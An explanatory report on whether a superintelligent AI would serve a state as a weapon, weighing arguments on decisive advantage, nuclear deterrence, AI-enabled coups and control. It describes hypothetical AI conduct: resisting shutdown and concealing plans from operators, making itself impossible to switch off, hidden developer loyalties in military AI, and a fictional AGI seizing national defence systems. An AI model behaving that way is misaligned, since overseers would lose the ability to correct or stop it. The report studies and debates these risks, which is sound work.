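# Whether a superintelligent AI could be used as a weapon of conquest, and how limited AI tools change war

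## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. No such system is publicly known to exist, but strategists already disagree about how one would affect war. Some think the first state to build one could dominate all the others. Critics answer that a superintelligence would not obey generals or yield to their threats, so no state would win the race to build it. Meanwhile, armed forces are adopting much more limited AI for logistics, planning and cyber operations, and these systems could still change who wins a war.

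The dispute about superintelligence is easiest to see in a case where a government has built a superintelligent system and orders it to defeat a rival state. The system might have to design new weapons, disable the rival's power grid or run the whole campaign.

The question of use is whether the system would carry out the order, which depends on both its ability and its willingness. It might have a winning plan and decline to act on it, or it might start work at once and fail because no factory can build what it has designed.

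Suppose the system declines. The government could try coercion, which means changing another party's behaviour by threatening or inflicting harm. It could threaten to erase the system, or damage some of the computers the system runs on and promise to stop when it complies. The government could also try trickery, for instance by feeding the system false reports that the rival has already attacked. Trickery is not strictly coercion, since a deceived system acts on what it takes to be good reasons, but a government whose orders had failed would probably consider both.

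An answer to one question does not settle the other. An AI that refuses an order might still yield to a threat, as people sometimes do. A system that obeys its owner might obey a thief just as readily, and the rival state can also make threats.

### Kinds of AI system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) objects that "human-level" is vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines AGI as a system that combines three properties: autonomy (it acts independently), generality (it can do many kinds of task) and intelligence (it does them well). He says existing systems had some of these properties but not the full combination. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than any person, and Aguirre compares it with companies and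 nations rather than with individuals.

Many writers use "superintelligence" and "AGI" loosely. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats them as the same thing. Companies also have their own usage. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its GPT-6 Astra model began the "AGI era". The difference between the two terms matters in war. An AI about as able as a good staff officer would give a state the equivalent of many more staff officers, which is a large but fairly familiar advantage. The claims about world domination depend on an AI far more capable than that.

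A limited AI tool does a bounded task, such as routing supplies or finding targets, for people who decide what to do with the result. Armed forces already use such tools. Aguirre's term "Tool AI" is broader. It includes extremely capable systems if they do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and if people can control them to a degree that matches their power.

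An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. A tool might list the weak points in a computer network and leave the rest to an analyst. An agent testing the same network would pick a weak point, break in, look around and choose its next move. Calling a system an agent describes how it works but implies very little about how intelligent it is. The agents now on sale are not superintelligent.

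Two military terms describe what these systems might change. The military balance is the relative ability of two sides to win a war or deter one. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. A tool that gets spare parts to the front faster may shift the balance between two armies, but the weaker side can still copy the tool, find allies or make conquest too damaging for the attacker. None of these responses would work against a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Fear of such an advantage can do damage before anyone has it because, as Aguirre argues, states race when each suspects that the other might reach it first.

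### Control and alignment

Control is people's ability to understand, direct, limit, override and shut down a system, regardless of the system's goals (the five parts follow a list by Aguirre). *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, though laws and standards often use the words interchangeably. In the paper, control prevents failures before or during an operation, while oversight consists of monitoring, review and correction, often afterwards. For example, an officer who can stop a drone before it fires has control, while one who reads the strike log the next morning has oversight and can change the rules for the next strike but not the outcome of the last.

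Control also requires somebody either to define in advance what the system may do or to judge each action quickly enough for the judgement to count. Manheim and Homewood draw on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, to add that designers need a known system and sufficient feedback from it. They consider it impossible to design controls that will limit failures if the context changes or nothing constrains the scope of action. An order to "defeat the rival" meets both conditions, because wars change quickly and the order sets almost no limits. Having a person approve the system's recommendations may not help much either, because approval is only a formality if that person has no time to examine them.

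Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what a particular person or group wants it to aim at. A system could therefore be aligned with a president but badly misaligned with the president's own army, or with the public. "Solving alignment" can also mean more than achieving this match. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a solution as both avoiding a loss of control and gaining the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which includes part of what this report calls control.

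A system can be aligned without being controlled. For example, a superintelligence that runs a country's defences might have exactly the same goals as its citizens, peace and freedom from foreign rule, but have made itself impossible to switch off so that no enemy could do so. The citizens would have no complaint as long as it judged well. But if it made a mistake, or they changed their minds and it did not, they could do nothing about it. Aguirre makes a similar point when he writes that a superhuman AI might treat people well, but the future would still belong to the AI.

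The reverse combination is more familiar. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. It tends to pursue whatever an automated grader would score highly, and he calls it "pretty misaligned". Its work may be disappointing, but a user has it under control if they run it in a sealed workspace, check each step and can end the session at any moment.

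Either one might be enough for the government in the example. It would not have to force a system that shared its aims, and it could make a system under firm control work for it whatever the system's own aims were. The hard case is a superintelligence that has other aims and that nobody can override.

### Wars that AI helps people fight and wars that AI directs

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguish two ways an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could cause a war for global domination. In ASI-enabled warfare, a state uses the ASI against its rivals, while in ASI-directed warfare, the ASI fights on its own behalf. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review article, similarly separates the danger that people will use AI to wage more powerful war from the danger that they will lose control of an AGI.

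Draper, in the 2020 preprint of *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, pointed out that an AI-enabled war can turn into an AI-directed one. A state starts a war with an AI in its service, and at some point the AI begins fighting for itself. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* contains a fictional example. In May 2030, an American AGI takes total control of the country's security and defence systems. Within 12 hours, its Chinese counterpart puts the threat at nearly 100 percent and responds worldwide. The two systems destroy each other along with almost all advanced technology, and neither country can tell who might have won. The story shows how a government could still nominally own a weapon after it had stopped making the decisions, though it isn't evidence that events would go this way.

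Limited AI tools fall in the enabled category, because people decide what to do with their output. Agents are harder to classify, because an agent can take many actions between one human decision and the next.

### Four positions

On the first view, a state that held a superintelligence could use it as a weapon. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take this possibility seriously in a strategy paper that Mowshowitz reviews in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction, is their plan for deterrence). The routes to military dominance in their paper include drone swarms, new electromagnetic-pulse devices and decisive cyber weapons.

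Others expect a superintelligent AI to obey nobody. Aguirre argues that people cannot control what they cannot understand or predict, and that such a system would absorb power rather than give it to its makers.

A superintelligence with altruistic and universal principles might also refuse on moral grounds, because it would have no reason to prefer one nation's victory. Carayannis and Draper (2023) come close to this view in *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*. They say a superintelligence's principles need to be altruistic and universal, but they think states would probably bend those principles to national ends.

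The remaining position is that war is limited by things other than intelligence, such as fuel, factories, distance and time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made the general objection, though not about war, when he argued that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes from Davis's review of the book.

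Davis's objection concerns ability, so it is compatible with any view about obedience. On both Aguirre's view and the moral one, the order fails, but the consequences for everyone else are very different. A system that refused to conquer out of principle would leave the rival state safe, while one that obeyed nobody might endanger the rival as much as its owner.

### AI capability in late 2026

The best AI systems of November 2026 help to solve mathematical problems that had defeated people for generations, but they still fall short at ordinary professional work. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI, measures systems by how long their tasks would take a human. In its original series, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled about every four months. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,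 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks whose results a computer can check, while judgement is improving more slowly. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer to the required standard than those of a year before. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. METR's best guess is that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of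 RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published test scores as showing only about 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Rodriguez also cites the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gives about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within a year. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so all evidence about how one would behave in a war is indirect.

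### What each kind of evidence can establish

An argument can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, and sometimes that it depends on a premise nobody had noticed, but it cannot make the premises true. A formal model does this more strictly, using mathematics, so the reader can see whether the result survives when one assumption changes. Planning exercises put people in an imagined crisis and record what they decide. They are good evidence about officials and officers but not about a superintelligence, because a human or a weaker AI has to play its part. Tests show how an existing system behaves under set conditions, and others can repeat them, though a stronger system or less controlled conditions may give a different result. Field observation shows how systems perform in actual war, but nobody can run the same war again without the AI, and the combatants have reasons to hide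 their failures or inflate their successes.

The last two can differ even outside war. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data from OpenAI and Google as proof that the best-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do. People disagree about how to interpret the gap. At a minimum, a good score on a planning or cyber test is weak evidence that a system will do as well in a campaign, where an opponent is trying to make it fail.

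## The case that superintelligence would be a weapon for whoever holds it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In his account, the first country to build a superintelligence uses it for weapons research, which goes so fast that a lead of a year or two in AI becomes a lead of decades in arms. The country can then destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival fires them. The country must be able to direct the system for any of this to work. If one of these steps failed, a state might still gain a great deal, but probably not the power to dominate everyone else.

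### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, notes on the relevant chapter, that he distinguishes having the advantage from using it. The holder could use it to form what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. But a government with the advantage might also leave the world roughly as it was.

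In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Whether such a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. A project six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's capability if the technology's capability doubles every year, but only about 1.6 percent if it doubles every month. Bostrom expected progress to accelerate once AI began improving itself, so a project that started just behind the leader could be far less capable by the time the leader reached superintelligence.

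He also set a demanding standard for what the system must be able to do. *Superintelligence 8* lists the "superpowers" he thought an AI might use to take control of the world, including technology research that creates military force. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so outperforming the best weapons laboratory would not be enough. Grace points out that even very capable AI might give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties could control different copies of it.

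In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a small group could get so far ahead. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better tools still tends to do research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

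This objection is much weaker against a superpower than against a small company. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would only have to slightly more than triple its output to outproduce all the others combined, if theirs stayed the same. But Christiano's point about spreading technology still applies, because the other countries would try to copy its technology. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the usual case for racing China to build powerful AI has a more basic gap, because it takes for granted that AI could give a modern superpower a decisive advantage.

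### From a lead in AI to a lead in arms

Aschenbrenner pictures billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human scientist, inventing new technology day and night. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also discusses "a century in a decade" and uses 1925 to 2025 as an example of a century's progress. In that time, people developed assault rifles, jet aircraft, radar, stealth technology, reconnaissance satellites and the atomic bomb.

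If each calendar year brought ten years of progress, an army whose country was two or three years behind in AI would be 20 to 30 years behind in equipment. Aschenbrenner sees a gap of that size between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The calculation works only if armies receive new weapons about as fast as laboratories invent them.

He answers that robots would also do the manufacturing. He thinks the leading economy could then grow by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy becomes almost 14 times larger in a decade, compared with about a third larger at 3 percent. He imagines the leader using this capacity to make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He also thinks it possible that a lead of only months would be decisive, because the first superintelligences could shut down older militaries by hacking them.

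Aschenbrenner himself gives a reason to doubt that the lead would last. In 2024 he wrote that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even the weights of a finished system (the numbers produced by training that make it work). A country that stole the weights would not have to train its own system, and it might reach superintelligence first if it took fewer precautions. The long military lead he describes therefore depends on much better security as well as fast research.

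### Limits from factories, materials and time

Ernest Davis objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. This objection applies directly to the step from research to weapons. Bostrom claims that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over nature. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a superintelligence's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be a closer comparison, since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but has not conquered mice.

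Davis also argues that running a machine faster only saves time, since a machine one-tenth as fast can do all the same things if its owner waits ten times as long. That is correct about what machines can do, but in a war the side that waits may lose. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* replies with a thought experiment about a company that acquires a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster. The expected result is that the company takes over the world unless the potion leaks or a rival buys it.

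Employees who think ten times faster still have to wait for steel, machine tools and test results. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, four for design and six for building factories, making parts and running flight tests. An AI that did the design work instantly would cut the total to six years, making the programme only about 1.7 times as fast. To do better, it would have to shorten the physical work too.

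The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how much of the work of developing a weapon can be physical. More than 80 percent of its roughly $2 billion cost went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the bombs' uranium and plutonium. Less than 5 percent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Much cleverer scientists might have found a cheaper way to make the material, but they would still have needed plants to make it in.

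In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defends Bostrom by arguing that an AI doesn't have to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage. Humans have one over chimpanzees, although human power is limited in important ways. This is a good answer to the claim that physical limits rule out domination, but it does little to show how quickly an AI could gain such an advantage. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* observes that changes in human intelligence cannot explain the huge growth in human capabilities over the last 20,000 years, which came from accumulated knowledge and technology.

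A superintelligence might avoid some of these delays. It could replace some tests with simulations, choose designs that existing factories can make, or concentrate on software, which needs no new factory. How much time this would save depends on the weapon, and Aschenbrenner doesn't try to estimate it. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the many frictions that could slow progress, but he believes a decisive advantage requires no "godlike" advances. His better evidence is the Gulf War, where the winning side's technology was decades ahead but still comprehensible.

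### Defeating nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons can protect a state that would lose a conventional war. If some of its warheads would survive a surprise attack and reach the attacker's cities, the attacker could lose more than any victory is worth. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can retaliate this way. A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power therefore requires a way to stop almost every warhead.

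Aschenbrenner suggests several ways to disarm an enemy that could work together. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into enemy territory and sabotage the weapons they found, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. As an example of missile defense, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones.

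A shield that stops 99 percent of incoming weapons is excellent against conventional attacks but poor against nuclear ones, because if a rival launched 1,000 warheads, about ten would get through. Aschenbrenner's combination of methods improves the odds considerably. If sabotage destroyed 99 percent of the warheads on the ground and the shield had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining ten, the chance of at least one getting through would be a little under 10 percent.

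But that figure depends on each interception succeeding or failing independently. A single undiscovered flaw in the shield could let all ten through, and the attacker could not rehearse the whole strike to find it. The attacker would also have to know how many warheads the rival had, including hidden ones.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more cautious than Aschenbrenner about this step. They discuss "superweapons", meaning feasible technological advances that would call nuclear deterrence into question. In a separate commentary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks writes that a controlled superintelligence would possibly give its holder a "strategic monopoly on power". He adds that this probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction, which he calls "a high bar". The claim therefore depends on whether the creators can control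 the system and whether it can find a way past the rival's nuclear weapons.

Even if such weapons are possible, the leader would need time to build them, and its rivals would still have working arsenals in the meantime. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that those rivals would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computers before the new weapons were ready. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing for this reason. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race raises the risk of war between great powers.

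Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will race. They conclude that cooperation is both possible and preferable. Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would be too unstable, because either side could gain a huge edge by secretly breaking it. Their disagreement with him is mainly about whether each side could verify that the other was holding back.

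### Iraq, the Spanish conquests and the nuclear monopoly

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but won the ground war in 100 hours. He puts the losses at 292 coalition dead and 31 coalition tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and over 3,000 Iraqi tanks. The war supports his claim that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a battle between large armies. Better training and leadership also helped the coalition, so technology doesn't explain the whole result.

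The 100 hours also cover only the ground attack. Before it, the coalition spent months moving its forces to the region and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition. The coalition's aim was to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. An American-led force invaded to overthrow him in 2003 and reached Baghdad in about three weeks, but years of insurgency followed. A state with a large lead in weapons may be able to destroy an army quickly and still struggle to govern the country.

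Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. In both cases a small force with steel weapons, horses and guns brought down an empire of millions.

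However, the Spaniards did not conquer either empire alone. At the final siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's population. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. Even then, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

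In the discussion below Grace's notes, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replies that an AI could recruit allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. That is a fair point, but if a superintelligence needs allies, its holder has to persuade other people to help, and those people can change sides.

The Spanish comparison has another weakness as an argument about owning a weapon: the Spaniards had the advantage themselves and used it for their own benefit. A closer parallel would be an empire that hired the conquistadors and expected them to hand over everything they took. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, also discusses cases where a stronger party dictated to a weaker one, but its main concern is that the AI itself would become the stronger party and leave humans with no say.

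The United States, with its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, is the closest example to a state that held a decisive lead and did not use it for conquest. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's account, describes two ways the United States might have used its monopoly. It could have threatened the Soviet Union and, if necessary, attacked it, as the mathematician John von Neumann and at times the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated. Or it could have created a world government. A milder version of the second idea, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have placed nuclear weapons under an international agency. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because the United States and its allies could have outvoted it.

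The monopoly may not have been a decisive advantage. The article discusses the cost of bombing 20 Soviet cities, but the United States didn't have 20 bombs in 1947. Declassified figures put the stockpile at nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The monopoly may therefore be another example of a brilliant invention that was of limited use until factories could produce enough of it. A commenter on Grace's notes also points out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

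Dialogue Review reports that Bostrom puts more weight on human restraint. People are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Governments also contain factions that may turn on each other, and a first strike would have killed huge numbers of people, required enormous spending and lost a great deal of public support. He thinks an AI acting for itself might not fear loss in the same way or have internal factions, so it would be more likely to use its advantage.

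This difference matters less if a government controls the AI as a weapon, because the government still decides whether to attack and still fears losing. But it could have less reason to hold back. In the article's scenario, a state can disarm every other country without killing anyone, which might well tempt a government that would never have bombed 20 cities.

### Who the holder would be

Aschenbrenner wants the holder to be an alliance of democracies led by the United States, with a lead of about two years. Once its victory was certain, the alliance would offer China and other adversaries a deal. The adversaries would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation, and the alliance would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. But the adversaries would have to rely on this promise after losing any means of enforcing it.

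Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, restrict its adversaries' access to them and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A coalition could use its lead to bargain for that cooperation, but if it slowed down as part of the bargain, it would give up some of the lead.

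In both plans, a state or an alliance holds the superintelligence, but the people who give it instructions might be a much smaller group. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country has so far needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the state, and coups often fail because enough of these people refuse. If AI systems and robots could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent.

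They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist that military AI systems obey him personally rather than the law. The developers could build in a loyalty to themselves that stayed hidden until the systems were in use throughout the armed forces. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan the coup or develop weapons. Aschenbrenner similarly fears that a perfectly obedient robot army and police force could protect a dictator from both coups and popular revolts, and so make the dictatorship permanent.

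The coup argument requires less of AI than the argument about world conquest. AI systems would have to replace a country's soldiers and officials, which might not take a superintelligence, but they would not have to defeat a foreign nuclear arsenal. The plotters would still need enough robots or other automated weapons to overpower any troops who resisted. Replacing soldiers and officials would also weaken one of the restraints that Bostrom saw in the 1940s, because a leader would have fewer people to convince before starting a war.

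Davidson and his co-authors describe what controllable AI would make possible. Their argument assumes obedience, because an AI that ignored its instructions would be useless to a coup leader who relied on it to obey. It therefore provides no evidence that a superintelligence would follow orders.

### What the argument takes for granted

Supporters of the weapon argument explain how superintelligence could enable faster research, mass production and attacks on nuclear forces, but they give much less support for the claim that its holder could direct it. Aschenbrenner says reliably controlling superhuman AI raises novel technical challenges, which he leaves to a different chapter. He wants a two-year lead partly to allow time to solve them, and thinks a country only two months ahead would have no margin for safety. His conclusion about military dominance therefore holds only if those challenges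 are solved.

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and treat losing control as the default outcome if AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible national programme, says that an AI-powered capability for disabling rival projects is useless if it behaves unpredictably or has serious unwanted side effects. The report recommends weighing the best available control techniques when deciding which capabilities to build, but it also insists on speed because it considers the race with China already under way.

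Supporters also assume that the system would work against its owner's enemies even if it did not share its owner's reasons. Critics dispute this. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep or lose control of it. Hendrycks thinks either outcome would threaten every other state, so he expects rivals to try to sabotage the project before they know which one they face.

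## The case that a superintelligence would not serve its owner

Hendrycks treats loss of control as one of two ways a superintelligence project could end, while Aguirre considers it close to the only one. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that the state that won the race would not control its superintelligence for long, if at all, so winning would determine only which country released it.

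Others expect disobedience because they think a wise enough system would refuse to kill. Both views face the objection that developers might train a superintelligence to want to obey.

### Five properties of control

Aguirre says control consists of five properties. Suppose a government has put a superintelligence in charge of a military campaign. Comprehensibility means the general staff can tell what the system is doing and why. Goal modification lets the government change the aim, perhaps from conquest to a ceasefire. Behavioural boundaries keep the system from forbidden actions, such as attacking neutral countries. Decision override lets an officer cancel a particular strike, and emergency shutdown stops the system altogether.

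Losing one property can make the others much less useful. An officer who can't work out why the system is moving a fleet has no good basis for cancelling the move, even if the override button works.

In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Aguirre pointed out that employees may disagree with their chief executive in many ways and still do as they are told. But they obey partly because the company can dismiss and replace them. A superintelligence would be much harder to replace, and it might be able to prevent its own dismissal.

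### A contest with a more capable opponent

Aguirre's first argument is that control is adversarial because it puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He expects any constraints they start with to fail.

A superintelligence could come into conflict with its owner without malice. Katzke and Futerman note that even harmless-looking goals could lead to a loss of control, because power is useful for achieving almost anything. A system told to keep an army supplied can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. It also has a reason to hide any plan to do so from its operators, who would correct it if they knew.

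However, the more intelligent side does not always win. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith says chimpanzees would have been wise to think carefully before building humans, and that people should be equally careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. But he adds that people will control many aspects of how they build and empower these agents. Chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

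*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) extends this reply by arguing that the imminent danger comes from an AI's control over critical infrastructure rather than from its intelligence. Even a system that could talk people into almost anything would face technical and institutional barriers, such as physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise an action. The paper concedes that these defences can fail where everything is digital, because an AI with the right credentials could move money or reconfigure cloud computers before anyone responded.

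This is a reasonable plan for living with a dangerous system, but it is less helpful to a government that wants a weapon. The system would need access to the networks, factories and drones that the plan keeps from it in order to run a campaign of conquest. The government could compromise by letting the system design weapons while people build and operate them. The government would keep physical control, but its engineers might be building machines they did not fully understand.

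### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's second argument applies even to a system whose aims match its owner's perfectly. He asks the reader to imagine a human chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than the executive does. In the executive's 40-hour week, the company gets through 2,000 hours of work, or about a year of 40-hour weeks. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff work 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

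Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the example in issue 435 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2025), and finds it quite persuasive. The staff in the story mean well and are not rebelling, but they cannot stop work for weeks whenever they need a signature. They develop procedures for getting around the chief executive and gradually take over most of the decisions.

In a hypothetical company with 100 decisions a day that deserve the chief executive's approval, there are 25,000 in a 250-day working year. An executive who spends ten minutes on each can make 240 in a 40-hour week, just under 1 percent of the year's total. The staff have to choose which 240 to send up, and their summaries will influence the executive's answers.

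In war, an owner who stops to think may also give the enemy time. A ten-minute pause is more than eight hours for a system running 50 times as fast, and a rival's system could use those hours to break into a network. The comparison fits cyber operations better than the movement of armies, because tanks take days to arrive however fast the planners think. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, and Aguirre suggested in his earlier essay that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people.

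But people can control a system without approving its every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures. These let a few people supervise a great deal of activity, provided they can still constrain the system when conditions change. An owner could also run the system more slowly.

Slowing a superintelligence down would not remove the other differences Aguirre describes, in complexity and depth of thought. The chief executive in his story could understand any memo the staff wrote, given enough time, but the owner of a superintelligence might study its war plan for a year and still not see why it should work.

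### Pressure to hand over decisions

Aguirre's third argument is that competition, along with the economic benefits of delegation, will weaken whatever controls people devise. Suppose two states at war each have a superintelligence. If one slows its system to human speed and checks every order, while the other lets its system act at once, the careful state may keep control of its AI but lose the war. Aguirre adds that AI systems may also spread on their own.

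A state can lose effective control this way without giving up formal authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes organisations that keep the right to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. If a superintelligence managed a country's air defences, ports and electricity supply, a president could still order a shutdown during a war, but the shutdown might do the country more damage than the enemy would.

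Katzke and Futerman add that the assumption behind the race makes loss of control more likely. They think a decisive advantage probably requires extremely rapid improvement. That would leave little time to develop control methods, and methods that work on one system may fail on one many times more capable. A race also moves money and staff from control research to making systems more powerful.

This argument is about the conditions in which people build AI, which they could change. Aguirre accepts that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, but developers would have to prove mathematically that their systems behaved as specified, and expand the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. He says this would mean reversing nearly all current priorities and practices. His conclusion is therefore much firmer about the present race than about superintelligence in general.

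### What the mathematics can prove

Two formal results appear to support a stronger conclusion. First, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; final journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible because it would require simulating a program that includes every program a computer can run, with input as complex as the state of the world.

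The argument builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

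The same reasoning rules out a perfect checker for harm. If an instruction that injures someone is added to the end of any harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original one stops. A checker that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The result concerns all possible programs, and it doesn't imply that any particular program can't be checked. A program that prints one word and stops is obviously harmless, and engineers have mathematically proved important properties of much larger programs, including the core of an operating system. A cautious government could run only the programs it had proved safe. This policy would exclude some harmless programs too, but it is consistent with the theorem.

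The proof also has almost nothing to do with intelligence. It applies to any machine that can run arbitrary programs, including an ordinary laptop, and people use laptops safely without a general method for predicting everything a laptop might do. The practical difficulty with a superintelligence is that its makers would have to define harm to people precisely enough for a proof, then apply that definition to a system whose behaviour depends on a vast number of learned parameters.

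The second result is the law of requisite variety, from the British cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to counter every disturbance that would otherwise push the outcome outside acceptable limits. Suppose there are 12 kinds of disturbance and the controller has three responses, each of which leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. At least one response must then be used for four or more disturbances, which produces at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is safe, the controller will fail against some disturbances.

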